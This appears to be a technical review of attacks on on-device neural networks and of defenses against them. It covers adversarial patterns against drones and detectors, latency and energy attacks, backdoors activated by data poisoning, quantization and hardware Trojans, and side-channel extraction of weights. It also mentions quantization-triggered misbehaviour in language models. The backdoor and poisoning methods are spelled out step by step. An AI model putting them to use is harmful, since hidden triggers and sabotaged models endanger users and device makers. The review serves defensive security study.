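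Other parts of the driving system also provide safeguards. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects without affecting the complete system. One reason is that a tracker follows objects from frame to frame and bridges short gaps in detection. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that an attack may have to fool the detector more than 98% of the time to change the tracker's output.

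An attacker can exploit the way a drone follows a person. The drone draws a box around the person in its camera image and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. Xie and colleagues printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the box shrink, so the drone flies closer, as if the person were moving away, for as long as the pattern works. The attack succeeded every time on a drone that the researchers had built and whose tracking model they fully knew. It also worked on the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, three commercial drones whose models they did not know. Demonstrations on these drones ended in capture or a crash. The person with the umbrella may be a criminal escaping the police or somebody trying to stop a stalker.

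### Who controls the input

The objection that users normally control what goes into their phones is convincing for an app that checks a photo of the user's skin. To fool the app, a stranger would have to alter the photo or, as Huang and colleagues point out, get a modified app onto the phone.

The objection does not apply to a camera in a public place, since neither the umbrella nor the sticker on the stop sign required access to the device. Anyone nearby can also play sounds to a microphone in a shared room, and Guyomard and colleagues say that gradient methods work well on audio. The product tests described above all involve cameras, so they do not show how well commercial voice products would resist such attacks.

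Sometimes the user is the attacker. For example, someone who wants to pass a bank's identity check under a false name controls both the phone and the picture in front of its camera. Who would gain from a wrong answer therefore matters more to a product maker than whether users normally control the input.

### Making a model miss its deadline

A camera that delivers 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. Even a correct detection may be useless for braking if it arrives much later. Attacks on timing exploit processing steps whose workload depends on the content of the input.

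Object detectors usually have such a step. They propose many overlapping boxes, and then a procedure called non-maximum suppression compares the boxes and removes duplicates. Comparing every pair of n boxes takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 200 million for 20,000. In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered pictures to make detectors produce as many boxes as possible. They ran the detectors on Nvidia's Jetson NX, a small computer for devices such as robots. Most of the altered pictures produced more than 20,000 false objects. Processing time rose from 16.4 to roughly 213 milliseconds with one model, 13 times as long, and was 11 times as long with a smaller one. The attack requires full knowledge of the model and control over the individual pixels.

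In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues re-examined this attack and three similar ones. They report that the attacks did not cause the claimed delays or transfer to other models, even within the same family, and that three defenses worked. They call the attacks "just fantasy" in their current form. Gu and colleagues agree that the results are strong evidence against a practical threat, but they point out that the conclusion about hardware is based on a calculation. Monteuuis and colleagues measured how long suppression takes for a given number of boxes on each platform, then compared that time with the 100 to 500 milliseconds they estimate applications can tolerate.

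By this calculation, the attacks cannot exceed that limit if a graphics processor does the suppression. On an ordinary processor, an attack can delay the older YOLOv5 detector by up to two seconds. YOLOv8 passes on at most 8,000 boxes instead of 25,000, which keeps the delay under half a second. A delay of 213 milliseconds would hardly matter for a camera that counts customers, but it is more than six times as long as a camera that has to process every frame can spend on each one.

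Where a limit is placed also matters. One setting that Monteuuis and colleagues tested limits how many boxes leave suppression. This protects the later steps, but suppression still has to process every box it receives. To protect suppression itself, the maker has to limit how many boxes enter it.

False objects can also pile up in a tracker, which keeps objects in memory for a while after they disappear. Gu and colleagues report that an attack called SlowTrack, measured on a Jetson AGX Orin, raised the number of tracked objects from about 20 to 1,678 and tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. The attack also ruined the tracker's accuracy, so a monitor that checks output quality could detect it.

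Attackers can add even more computation when models run in a chain. A traffic camera may detect vehicles and then read each number plate, so every false car triggers another plate reading. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) first identify which branch of such a chain needs the most computation, then alter the picture to target it. In their example, reading a plate takes 32 times as much computation as recognising a person. Creating false cars multiplied the total computation by 1,254, compared with only 41 for false people.

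Five of their six test systems used untrained weights, so the sixth, which they built to resemble a real product, is more informative. Its speed fell from 0.578 pictures a second to 0.006, or about one picture every three minutes. Limiting the queues between the models restored the speed, but the system then discarded 96.7% of its detections without warning, which for a safety camera may be as bad as the delay.

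Some timing attacks do not require control over an image file. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, by Muller, Song and colleagues, studied attacks on what a camera records from the scene. Gu and colleagues cite delays of up to 8.1 seconds from that work, which used a projector. Vehicles that share sensor data can also receive harmful data by radio. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) sent such data on a real vehicle testbed and slowed the shared processing by a factor of more than 90, to over three seconds per frame. Gu and colleagues know of no full test of any such attack on the road.

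### Draining the battery

Some accelerators save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Neural networks produce many zeros, because a common operation called ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Sponge examples are inputs designed to increase computation, for instance by leaving fewer zeros to skip. Their effect on image classifiers seems to be small. Gu and colleagues cite a later study in which energy use rose by at most about 3% and the original results could not be reproduced.

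An attacker who can interfere with training has more influence. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, changed the goal of training for part of the data. Instead of minimising the loss L, training minimises

L − λE

where E estimates how many values inside the network are not zero, and λ sets the strength of the attack. Each internal value φ adds φ²/(φ² + σ) to E. Because σ is tiny, this is close to 1 unless φ is almost exactly zero. The finished model stays nearly as accurate but uses more energy on every input. In a simulated accelerator, according to Gu and colleagues, energy use rose by up to 57%.

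Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried the attack on real phones in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*. On a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip, the clean version of a small image classifier used 16% of the battery over a long run, while the more strongly poisoned versions used 20% to 21%. They could not draw a firm conclusion for the older Snapdragon 845, which has less advanced acceleration.

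Even the result on the newer chip is uncertain. According to the phone's own current and voltage readings, the clean model averaged 6.3 watts and the most strongly poisoned one 7.1 watts, but the poisoned model also finished about 9% sooner, so it used only about 2% more energy. Huang and colleagues also report longer delays in their summary of the experiment, which these run times do not support.

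A percentage increase in energy use can amount to little energy. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) attacked spiking neural networks, a low-power design in which units communicate through brief pulses. They found a single pattern that raises energy consumption when added to any input. For a gesture detector that runs once a second on Intel's Loihi chip, they estimate an extra 70 joules a day, or about 7 watt-hours a year, which is less than half the capacity of a phone battery. They based the estimate on operation counts and did not measure the chip's consumption.

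A larger effect is possible when a device can stop early on easy inputs. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment with a network split between a small device and the cloud. The device normally answers by itself when its part of the network is confident enough. Altered inputs forced 96% of cases to the cloud on one dataset and 99.97% on another. The average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds, from 0.5 on the first dataset and 7.4 on the second. An attack like this could also reduce the user's privacy, since data that would have stayed on the device are sent to the cloud.

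### Adversarial training and its cost

The best-known defense against misleading inputs is adversarial training. In each round, the maker attacks its own model and then trains it to give the right answer on the altered inputs. In symbols, training looks for the weights w that minimise the average of

max L(w, x + δ), with every |δ_i| ≤ ε

If the maker uses projected gradient descent with ten steps, each training round needs ten extra gradient calculations, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. The finished model needs no extra computation on the device, which makes the method attractive for the smallest chips. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that an earlier survey counts the method among the few defenses that microcontrollers can support.

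The derivation above explains the loss of accuracy. For the weighted sum with 150,528 inputs, keeping the attacker's largest shift below 1 at ε = 1/255 would require an average weight of about 0.0017 instead of 0.01. The model would have to stop using many weak clues that are each easy to disturb but together help it classify normal pictures. Deep networks face a similar trade-off. The loss depends on the model, the data and the chosen ε, so the product's maker has to measure it.

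Adversarial training can also protect against delays. *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) describes a version for object detectors that raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX. In both uses, the protection is strongest against the kinds of change used in training. A model trained on changes of 1/255 per value may still fail on a sticker that completely changes a few hundred pixels, and such training cannot correct a false lidar signal.

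Evidence from finished products is scarce. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on attacks and defenses for models that run on devices. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial examples, but none of the defense papers did. There is plenty of general research on adversarial training, but a maker who relies on it has to repeat the attack on the quantized and converted model, on each chip, because attackers will have that version.

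## Backdoors and altered weights

An attacker who can change a model can choose what mistake it makes, whereas an adversarial example exploits a mistake the model already makes. For example, a camera with a backdoor might detect people normally unless they are holding a certain sign, which is called the trigger. Most triggers are part of the input, but a physical fault in the chip can also be one.

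The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to a few pictures and gives them a false label. Training then minimises

Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x_t), y_t)

where L measures the error, x is a normal picture with its correct label y, and x_t is a picture with the trigger and the attacker's label y_t. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, report that 500 such pictures among 50,000 are enough.

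The pictures in an accuracy test do not contain the trigger, so the test measures only how the model handles normal pictures. Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on normal pictures, and attack success, which is the share of pictures containing the trigger that get the attacker's answer. A product maker who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy.

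### Checking a downloaded model

A pretrained model can already contain a backdoor when a maker downloads it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) recommends checking the file's digital signature or its checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. This confirms that the file is the one the publisher released, but the publisher's version can itself contain a backdoor. Provenance records, which list where each model came from and who changed it, can't rule out a backdoor either. They are most useful after someone discovers a bad model, because the maker can use them to find every product that contains it.

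Smith and Ingram also recommend scanning models. More than 100 malicious models turned up on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, but these contained ordinary malware that ran when someone opened the file. A scanner for malicious code does not check the weights for backdoors.

Neural Cleanse, one of the best-known backdoor scanners, calculates for each class the smallest change that would make the model put any picture in that class. If changing nine pixels is enough for one class and the others need hundreds, the first class probably has a backdoor. This method only works if the backdoor is active in the scanned version of the model.

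### Changing the installed file

An attacker who starts from a finished product usually has a model that does not support training. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a branch to the model. The branch contains a small network that detects the trigger, followed by a few operations that select the output.

Neural networks have no "if" statement, so the researchers built one from arithmetic. Let f(x) be the original output, g(x) the estimated probability that the trigger is in the picture, and o the output the attacker wants. A few standard operations turn g(x) into a switch c, which is 1 if g(x) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The altered model returns

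c·o + (1 − c)·f(x)

so it gives its original answer unless the branch detects a trigger.

To train the detector, Li and colleagues took five photos of each trigger and pasted them into public pictures at different sizes, angles and brightness levels. They then asked 30 people to photograph their own versions of the triggers. The detector found 89% of the warning icons shown on a phone screen, 73% of the face masks and 58% of the handwritten letters. The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% is the detector's overall accuracy for the icon, including on pictures without a trigger. False alarms reduced the accuracy of five well-known models by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, and the branch added less than 2 milliseconds.

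The researchers also tried the attack on their own copies of 116 Android apps. Of these, 54 still ran normally with the altered model. Another 34 refused to run because they detected that someone had repackaged them, and the rest failed mostly because the tool did not support their models. To reach another person's phone, an attacker could intercept a model download or install a malicious app that replaces a model in shared storage.

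Anyone who compares the altered model's structure with the original will see the extra branch. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes a method that leaves the structure unchanged. It copies the layers and weights from an app's file into a trainable model, checks that the copy behaves like the original, and then trains the backdoor into the existing weights. The trigger is an imperceptible pattern that differs from picture to picture, and a camera would probably fail to capture a pattern that fine.

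Attackers can also rewrite weights without training. Qi (2022), in *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, criticised earlier attacks of this kind for relying on gradients, which real attackers often lack. TYPHON, a 2026 attack that Huang and colleagues describe in their survey, does not need gradients. It makes a writable copy of the app's model, calculates new values for selected weights and writes them in. This can create a backdoor or reduce the model's accuracy generally.

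An attacker can do this with arithmetic alone. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the score for a class depends on two internal values, which are 2 and 1 for normal pictures but 2 and 4 when the trigger is present. The attacker lowers the first value's weight by 1 and raises the second's by 2. The score for normal pictures stays the same (−1·2 + 2·1 = 0), while the score for triggered pictures rises by 6 (−1·2 + 2·4 = 6).

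In a real model, the internal values vary from picture to picture and many weights interact. Huang and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding weights that control the chosen behaviour without affecting normal results. They call TYPHON practical, but their survey gives no success rates, and Huang also led the work on TYPHON.

All of these attacks change the model file, so a device could catch them by checking the file's signature every time it loads the model. MMGuard adds a similar check to Android apps, comparing the model's checksum with a recorded one at start-up. According to Huang and colleagues, it worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up. However, the check runs inside the app, so someone who controls the phone can remove it. This makes it better at protecting a phone's owner from outsiders than at protecting the app's maker from the owner.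 It also misses any change made before the maker recorded the checksum.

### Backdoors that quantization activates

A maker can scan a downloaded model, correctly find no working backdoor, and then activate one by converting the model to 8-bit form. Conversion rounds the weights, so many different floating-point models become the same 8-bit model. With a scale of 0.01, for example, every weight between 0.735 and 0.745 becomes 74. An attacker can therefore look for a floating-point model that behaves well until somebody converts it.

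Ma and colleagues did this in two steps. They first trained a model with an ordinary backdoor and recorded its 8-bit version. They then retrained the floating-point model to give correct answers even when the trigger was present, while adding a penalty for any change to the 8-bit version:

(1/n) Σ (q_i − q_i′)² + (S − S′)²

Here q_i and S are the current integer weights and scale, and q_i′ and S′ are the recorded ones. The researchers also limited how far each weight could move. Each change is tiny, but they add up over millions of weights.

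The attack was tested on three networks and three image datasets. The trigger had no effect on the floating-point models, but after they were converted to 8-bit with the standard tools in TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT) or PyTorch Mobile, the attack succeeded almost every time. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the floating-point models. Two of them, ABS and MNTD, also missed the active backdoor in the 8-bit models, so scanning the converted model helps only if the scanner works on that format.

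Makers have practical reasons to scan only the original model. Most scanners are built for floating-point numbers, and each converted version needs its own scan. The 8-bit models were also very slow on the researchers' computer, at about six seconds per picture. Conversion tools such as REOM have since removed some of these difficulties.

Other researchers have found the same effect. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), attack success on one set of pictures rose from 9% to 29% before conversion to 96% to 100% with 4-bit weights. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated that attack and measured more than 90% success with 8-bit weights. According to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), quantization alone can now also cause harmful behaviour in language models, without any trigger in the input.

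Google's team told Ma and colleagues that changes to its converter could not prevent the attack, because quantization itself is the cause. Ma and colleagues instead recommend adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion. This pushes some weights across a rounding boundary, so the converted model differs from the 8-bit model the attacker prepared. Retraining the downloaded model for a new task might have a similar effect, but the researchers assume that the victim converts the model as received.

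Comparing outputs before and after conversion misses this backdoor if the tester uses only normal pictures, because both versions classify those correctly and disagree mainly on pictures with the trigger. Small disagreements would not raise suspicion, since quantization without a backdoor also changes some answers. An automatic search for inputs on which the two versions disagree strongly would be a better test, although it would also find harmless rounding errors.

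### Backdoors split between the model and the chip

Testing the converted model on a computer can still miss a backdoor that depends on the chip, such as a hardware Trojan, which is a hidden malicious change to a circuit. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) made a circuit assign a selected input to a class of their choice by altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons (units that each compute one internal value) in one layer.

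Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, divided the work between the model and the chip so that any picture containing the trigger would activate the backdoor. In the simplest version, they change one neuron in the first layer, which computes

a = σ(Σ w_i x_i + b)

where σ is a function that never decreases as its input grows. They set all of the neuron's weights to zero except those for a square of 3 by 3 pixels, so the rest of the picture has no effect on it. They then make each pixel in the square as bright as possible where its weight is positive and as dark as possible where it is negative. This square is the trigger. Finally, they adjust b so that a is high for the trigger and low for normal pictures. The change hardly affects the model's answer, so the model on its own still classifies triggered pictures correctly.

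The chip contains a small circuit that monitors this neuron. In the 32-bit floating-point format, a number with exponent field e has a magnitude of at least 2^(e−127), so if e is 130 or more, the magnitude is at least 8. The circuit can therefore detect an unusually high value by comparing a few bits, without doing any arithmetic. A second circuit then raises the score of the attacker's class above all the others.

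Someone who inspects the first layer closely might notice the altered neuron. The researchers therefore also built a version with one altered neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers. The circuit reacts only if all three values are high.

| Pictures | Loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) | Attack success, one neuron | Attack success, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0–0.4 | 100% | 100% |
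| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.1–1.0 | 100% | 97% |
| Small photos, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.2–1.8 | 100% | 94–96% |
| Photos, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 0.8–2.8 | 100% | 93–97% |

Without the malicious chip, the model put at most 0.6% of triggered pictures in the attacker's target class. A maker could easily mistake the loss of accuracy on clean pictures for an effect of quantization.

Neural Cleanse and MNTD failed to flag the model in any trial. Two other detectors, IBD-PSC and TED, are designed to identify triggered pictures from the model's behaviour. They scored between 0.47 and 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. They scored 0.89 or more against DFBA, a conventional backdoor that is entirely in the weights. Retraining the model or pruning it (removing little-used neurons) still left attack success at 89.5% or higher.

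These results partly follow from how the researchers ran the tests. They used all four detectors on the model without the malicious chip, but that model classifies triggered pictures correctly, so there was no misbehaviour to find. On the complete system, they tried only STRIP and BBCaL, which need only inputs and outputs. Both did little better than guessing, but they did about as badly against DFBA, which Neural Cleanse and MNTD also missed. The experiments therefore show that testing the model alone is not enough, but leave open whether a good test of the finished device would detect the attack.

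The attack also requires a malicious chip supplier that can change both the circuit and the weights. Amgain and colleagues consider makers who order custom chips for their models and exclude general-purpose processors. They cite backdoors that researchers have documented in other kinds of chips, but acknowledge that such attacks on machine-learning accelerators have not been widely reported. A typical camera maker that buys a standard chip is a less likely victim than a company that hands its model to an outside design house.

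It is also unclear how easily someone could find the circuit. The researchers estimate that it adds at most 0.1% to the chip's area. It adds at most 0.05% to power use in two of the three designs, but up to 3.4% in the smallest. These figures come from design software rather than a manufactured chip. The researchers also argued that hardware tests would miss the circuit, but they did not run any. Their designs used 32-bit floating-point numbers, while many embedded models use 8-bit integers. These have no exponent, so an attacker would need a different comparison, although the principle should still work.

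Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible for a maker who supplied the original model to check the finished chip for changed weights, because the design files may be encrypted and the weights may be locked inside the hardware. Makers who use standard chips can face a milder form of this problem. If the vendor's compiler is closed, as it is for two of the chips that Axis supports, they cannot easily check what it did to the model.

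Even testing the finished device with the right trigger might not reveal the backdoor. The circuit could include a counter that keeps the backdoor inactive until a car has driven a certain distance. It could also require two triggers together. In tests of the two-trigger design, the backdoor activated every time both triggers were present and never with only one.

As a defense, Amgain and colleagues suggest design tools that compare the compiled model with the chip's layout. According to *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), checks before manufacture still require much manual work. These checks also cannot reveal changes that a factory makes afterwards. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's developers, recommends inspecting the manufactured chip and monitoring the model's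 internal behaviour during use. The HAMLOCK experiments did not test either measure.

### Chips designed to wear out

A malicious factory can also damage a model's results without a trigger, extra circuits or any change to the weights. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that swaps the input wires of selected adders, the circuits that add numbers. The results stay correct at first because A + B equals B + A. But some transistors wear faster the more often their input is 0, and the swap exposes chosen transistors to more zeros. They slow down as they age, until the adder no longer finishes in time and produces errors.

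In simulations of four years of use, accuracy fell by an average of 51% for convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and 14% for transformers, the type behind most language models. The chip would pass a factory test because its results are correct when it is new. A maker could detect the decline by regularly testing devices in use on pictures with known answers, but would still have to work out whether sabotage or ordinary wear caused it.

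## Reading secrets from power use and electromagnetic emissions

A chip that works as designed can still reveal the model it runs, because its power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Someone who measures these variations can work out the numbers. Engineers call these signals side channels, and researchers have used them since the 1990s to extract secret keys from devices such as smart cards. An attacker needs this method to extract an embedded model mainly when copying the model file or the device's memory fails.

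Side channels can reveal the model's architecture (the types, sizes and order of its layers), its weights, or the data a user gives it. Some of these are much harder to recover than others, and an attack that recovers one is little evidence that the others can be recovered.

### Why power use depends on data

A digital circuit draws extra current when a bit switches between 0 and 1. Changing a register, a small store inside the processor, from 0000 to 1111 switches four bits, so it uses slightly more power than changing it from 0000 to 0001, which switches only one. Changing currents also create magnetic fields, which a small coil near the chip can pick up.

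Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, divide a chip's power use into four parts:

P_total = P_data + P_op + P_const + P_noise

P_data depends on the numbers being processed, and P_op depends on the operation being performed. P_const is always the same, so the attacker can subtract it. P_noise is random, and averaging many measurements of the same computation reduces it. An attacker who wants the architecture looks mostly at the pattern of operations, while one who wants weights or inputs has to measure the much smaller differences that the data cause.

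Attackers usually predict these differences using either Hamming weight or Hamming distance. The Hamming weight of a number is how many of its bits are 1. The Hamming distance between two numbers is how many bits change when one replaces the other. For example, 15 (1111) has a Hamming weight of 4, and its Hamming distance from 9 (1001) is 2.

### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

Correlation power analysis exploits the way a model adds up products one after another. If z_i is the running total, x_i an input and w_i a weight, then

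z_(i+1) = w_i·x_i + z_i, with z_0 = 0

The attacker runs the model many times with different known inputs and records the power use or emissions over time (a trace) for each run. For every possible value of the weight, the attacker calculates what the total would have been in each run and predicts the power use from the total's set or changed bits. The right value should give the predictions that best match the measurements.

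Suppose the first weight is either 3 or 5, and the attacker has made four measurements in arbitrary units:

| Input | Total if w = 3 | Bits set | Total if w = 5 | Bits set | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 | 14.2 |
| 7 | 21 (10101) | 3 | 35 (100011) | 3 | 12.9 |

The usual measure of the match between predictions h and measurements p is Pearson's correlation:

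r = Σ(h − h̄)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

where h̄ and p̄ are the averages. It comes to 0.99 for a weight of 3 and −0.08 for a weight of 5, so the attacker chooses 3. A weight of 6 would have matched equally well, because doubling a whole number only shifts its binary digits. The next addition can settle such ties.

The attacker then uses the recovered weight to calculate the first total and tests candidates for the second weight. A real 8-bit weight has 256 candidates, and the attacker has to repeat this process for every weight in the model. If the attacker guesses a weight wrong, the total used to test the next one will also be wrong.

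How well this works depends heavily on how many calculations the chip does at once. A simple microcontroller does roughly one at a time. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered one 32-bit weight exactly from such a chip, with 99% success from 171 traces. The network had just 67 weights, and the target was the first one it used. The researchers had previously recorded 50,000 traces on the same board with known weights to learn how it leaks.

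An accelerator does many multiplications at once, and their power use adds together. Brosch and colleagues measured the total power of a programmable chip running at only 1 MHz and could no longer recover weights once eight multiplication units worked in parallel. Even in a simulation without noise, the limit was about 15 units. Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, probably has 4,096 such units. To attack a chip like that, an attacker needs a probe small enough to pick up only a few units at a time.

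### Recovering the layers of an Edge TPU model

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered the layer settings of models running on the Edge TPU. These settings include each layer's type, the number and size of its filters, and its activation function (the simple operation applied to each result).

The researchers took the fan and heat sink off a development board and used a motorised table to scan the chip with an electromagnetic probe and find the spot with the strongest signal. They also used an oscilloscope and a device that starts the recording when it detects a certain pattern in the signal. The attacker must be able to run other models on the same hardware and choose the victim model's inputs, but does not need to see that model's outputs.

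A layer's signal depends on the layers before it, because they determine how much data it receives. With about 5,500 possible settings for each layer, two layers allow about 30 million combinations. The researchers avoided testing every combination by working through the model in order. They ran each possible first layer on the chip, compared its signal with the victim model's, and kept the best match. They then added each possible second layer after it and repeated the comparison, continuing in this way through the remaining layers.

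Across 18 models designed for the chip, the method recovered an average of 99.91% of the settings, and it made no mistakes on 14 of the models. A typical error was finding 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. The method takes about three hours per layer, so a 28-layer model takes three and a half days, and the largest model tested, with 242 layers, takes a month.

In 17 of the models, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers. The researchers could not always identify those earlier layers from the signal. The accuracy figure does not reflect this difficulty, because they assumed in the tests that the attacker would guess correctly.

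They also did not recover any weights, so an attacker would learn the model's architecture but not have a working copy. Makers who retrain a public model often use a known architecture anyway. The architecture is most useful for preparing to steal the weights, since that attack requires knowing the order of the calculations. The researchers reported the weakness to Google.

### Recovering weights from edge GPUs

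In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights of EfficientNet, a well-known image classifier, from the graphics processors (GPUs) of two Nvidia Jetson boards. They removed the heat sinks and placed a probe beside small components near the chip.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Time to collect the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
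| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

Once the data had been collected, calculating each weight took five or six minutes. At six minutes each, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, although the work could be split among many machines.

On the Orin Nano, the attack stopped after the first layer because one instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the results. The attacker must guess all four weights at once, which raises the number of candidates from 256 to about 4.3 billion. Choosing inputs that make three of the products zero would let the attacker guess one weight at a time, but the researchers did not establish whether this works in deeper layers.

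The attacker also needs an identical board to practice on and must know the model's architecture. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommends that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access. Those guidelines cannot stop a buyer from attacking their own device.

A follow-up, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), extended the attack to Tensor Cores, the parts of newer Nvidia chips that specialise in multiplying matrices. It also found that the emissions of a GPU running a language model carry information 100 cm away, through glass. *Kraken* describes this second result as exploratory, so it is not evidence that anyone can copy a model from across a room.

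### Why a whole model is much harder

Most of these experiments recover a few weights from the first layers and suggest that the rest could be recovered given enough time. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues tested that assumption in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, published in November 2026. Their team includes several of the researchers behind BarraCUDA.

They simulated an attacker with perfect measurements, who sees the exact number of set or changed bits at every step. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover a key of AES, the standard encryption method. Models were far harder, even when the goal was only a copy as accurate as the original:

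| Target | Layers | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES key | – | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, at 9.7 million and 11 million, so the difference comes mainly from depth. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 would have cost more than $5,000 in rented computing time.

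Floating-point rounding is one reason an attacker may be unable to distinguish two possible weights. A 16-bit floating-point number stores about three significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Just above 0.5 the gap is about 0.0005, while between 8 and 16 it is about 0.008. Suppose the attacker wants to distinguish a weight of 0.5 from its neighbour 0.5005, and the input is 1. If the running total is 0 before the product is added, the new totals differ. If it is 8, both new totals are 8.5, because the format cannot store 8.5005. The attacker then predicts the same power use for both weights, so even perfect measurements would not help distinguish them.

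For the first weight in a filter, neighbouring candidates gave the same total for about 25% of inputs. The share rose to about half for the second weight and approached 100% for the last ones, because the running total tends to grow. Designers of encryption, by contrast, want any change in the key to alter the result as much as possible, which also makes wrong guesses easy to recognise.

The other cause is that the data become less varied in deeper layers. A classifier gradually discards the differences between one cat picture and another, since all of them should lead to the same answer. ReLU removes more variation by setting every negative value to zero. Correlation analysis requires each weight to act on many different values. If a weight's input is zero in every run, the weight never affects the total, and the attacker cannot recover it.

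Qaiss and colleagues reduced this problem by using real pictures as inputs, which produce more variation inside the model than random noise does. An image model also applies each filter at many positions, so for each weight their improved attack picks the position where the inputs vary most. Without this step, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

Noise makes the weights harder to recover. To find a realistic level, the researchers increased the noise in their simulation until it gave results like those of BarraCUDA. The resulting noise had a standard deviation of 850. By comparison, at most 16 bits can change in a 16-bit number. With 12.24 million traces at that noise level, they exactly recovered 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of a trained EfficientNet and 1.74% in the second.

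Under conditions like BarraCUDA's, the same simulation recovered 86% and 76%. Those conditions help the attacker because the weights are random numbers between −5 and 5 instead of trained ones, and because the attacker gets the correct earlier values at each step, so mistakes cannot build up. BarraCUDA is therefore good evidence that edge GPUs leak weights, but weak evidence that anyone can steal a complete trained model from one.

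The simulation used 16-bit floating-point numbers, but many small devices use 8-bit integers, as does every model on the Edge TPU. Chips normally add the products of these integers in 32-bit registers without rounding, so the first cause should disappear, though the loss of variety in deep layers would remain. BarraCUDA needed an average of about 300,000 traces per integer weight and up to 20 million per floating-point weight, but the two boards also differ in other ways. Qaiss and colleagues leave integer models to future work, and nobody in the research described here has extracted a complete trained model of realistic depth from either kind of device.

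### When an approximate copy is enough

A copied model may work well even if thousands of its weights are slightly wrong, whereas a cryptographic key is useless if one bit is wrong. In the simulation, 5,000 traces were enough to make a copy of the small classifier that matched the original's accuracy of about 84%, though even 150,000 were not enough to recover every weight exactly.

Rounding can prevent the attacker from recovering a weight exactly, but it also makes small errors in the copy matter less. If 0.5 and 0.5005 lead to the same total after rounding, it hardly matters which one the copy contains. ReLU removes other errors because it turns all negative values into zero, so a wrong negative value has the same effect as the right one. The attack sometimes reversed the sign of all the weights for one class in the last layer, which ruined the results for that class, but an attacker can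 notice and correct this with a few labelled pictures.

The approximate copy was also as useful as an exact one for making adversarial examples. Even a partial copy helps, because the attacker can keep the layers that were copied accurately and retrain the rest with less data than a new model would need. *Kraken* notes that if a maker has adapted a public model by changing a small subset of its weights, the attacker only has to recover that subset.

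These results assume perfect measurements. Adding a small amount of noise, with a standard deviation of 4, raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer classifier from 5,000 to about 200,000. At a standard deviation of 16, 800,000 traces were not enough.

### Reading the user's data

An attacker has to measure a user's own device to read that user's data, and the device may process a particular photo only once. The attacker usually prepares on an identical device by recording traces for known inputs and training a second model to convert traces back into data.

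In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues report using a generative neural network to reconstruct images processed on the Edge TPU from measurements of the chip's emissions. They did this for several model architectures, and they consider biometric and medical images most at risk.

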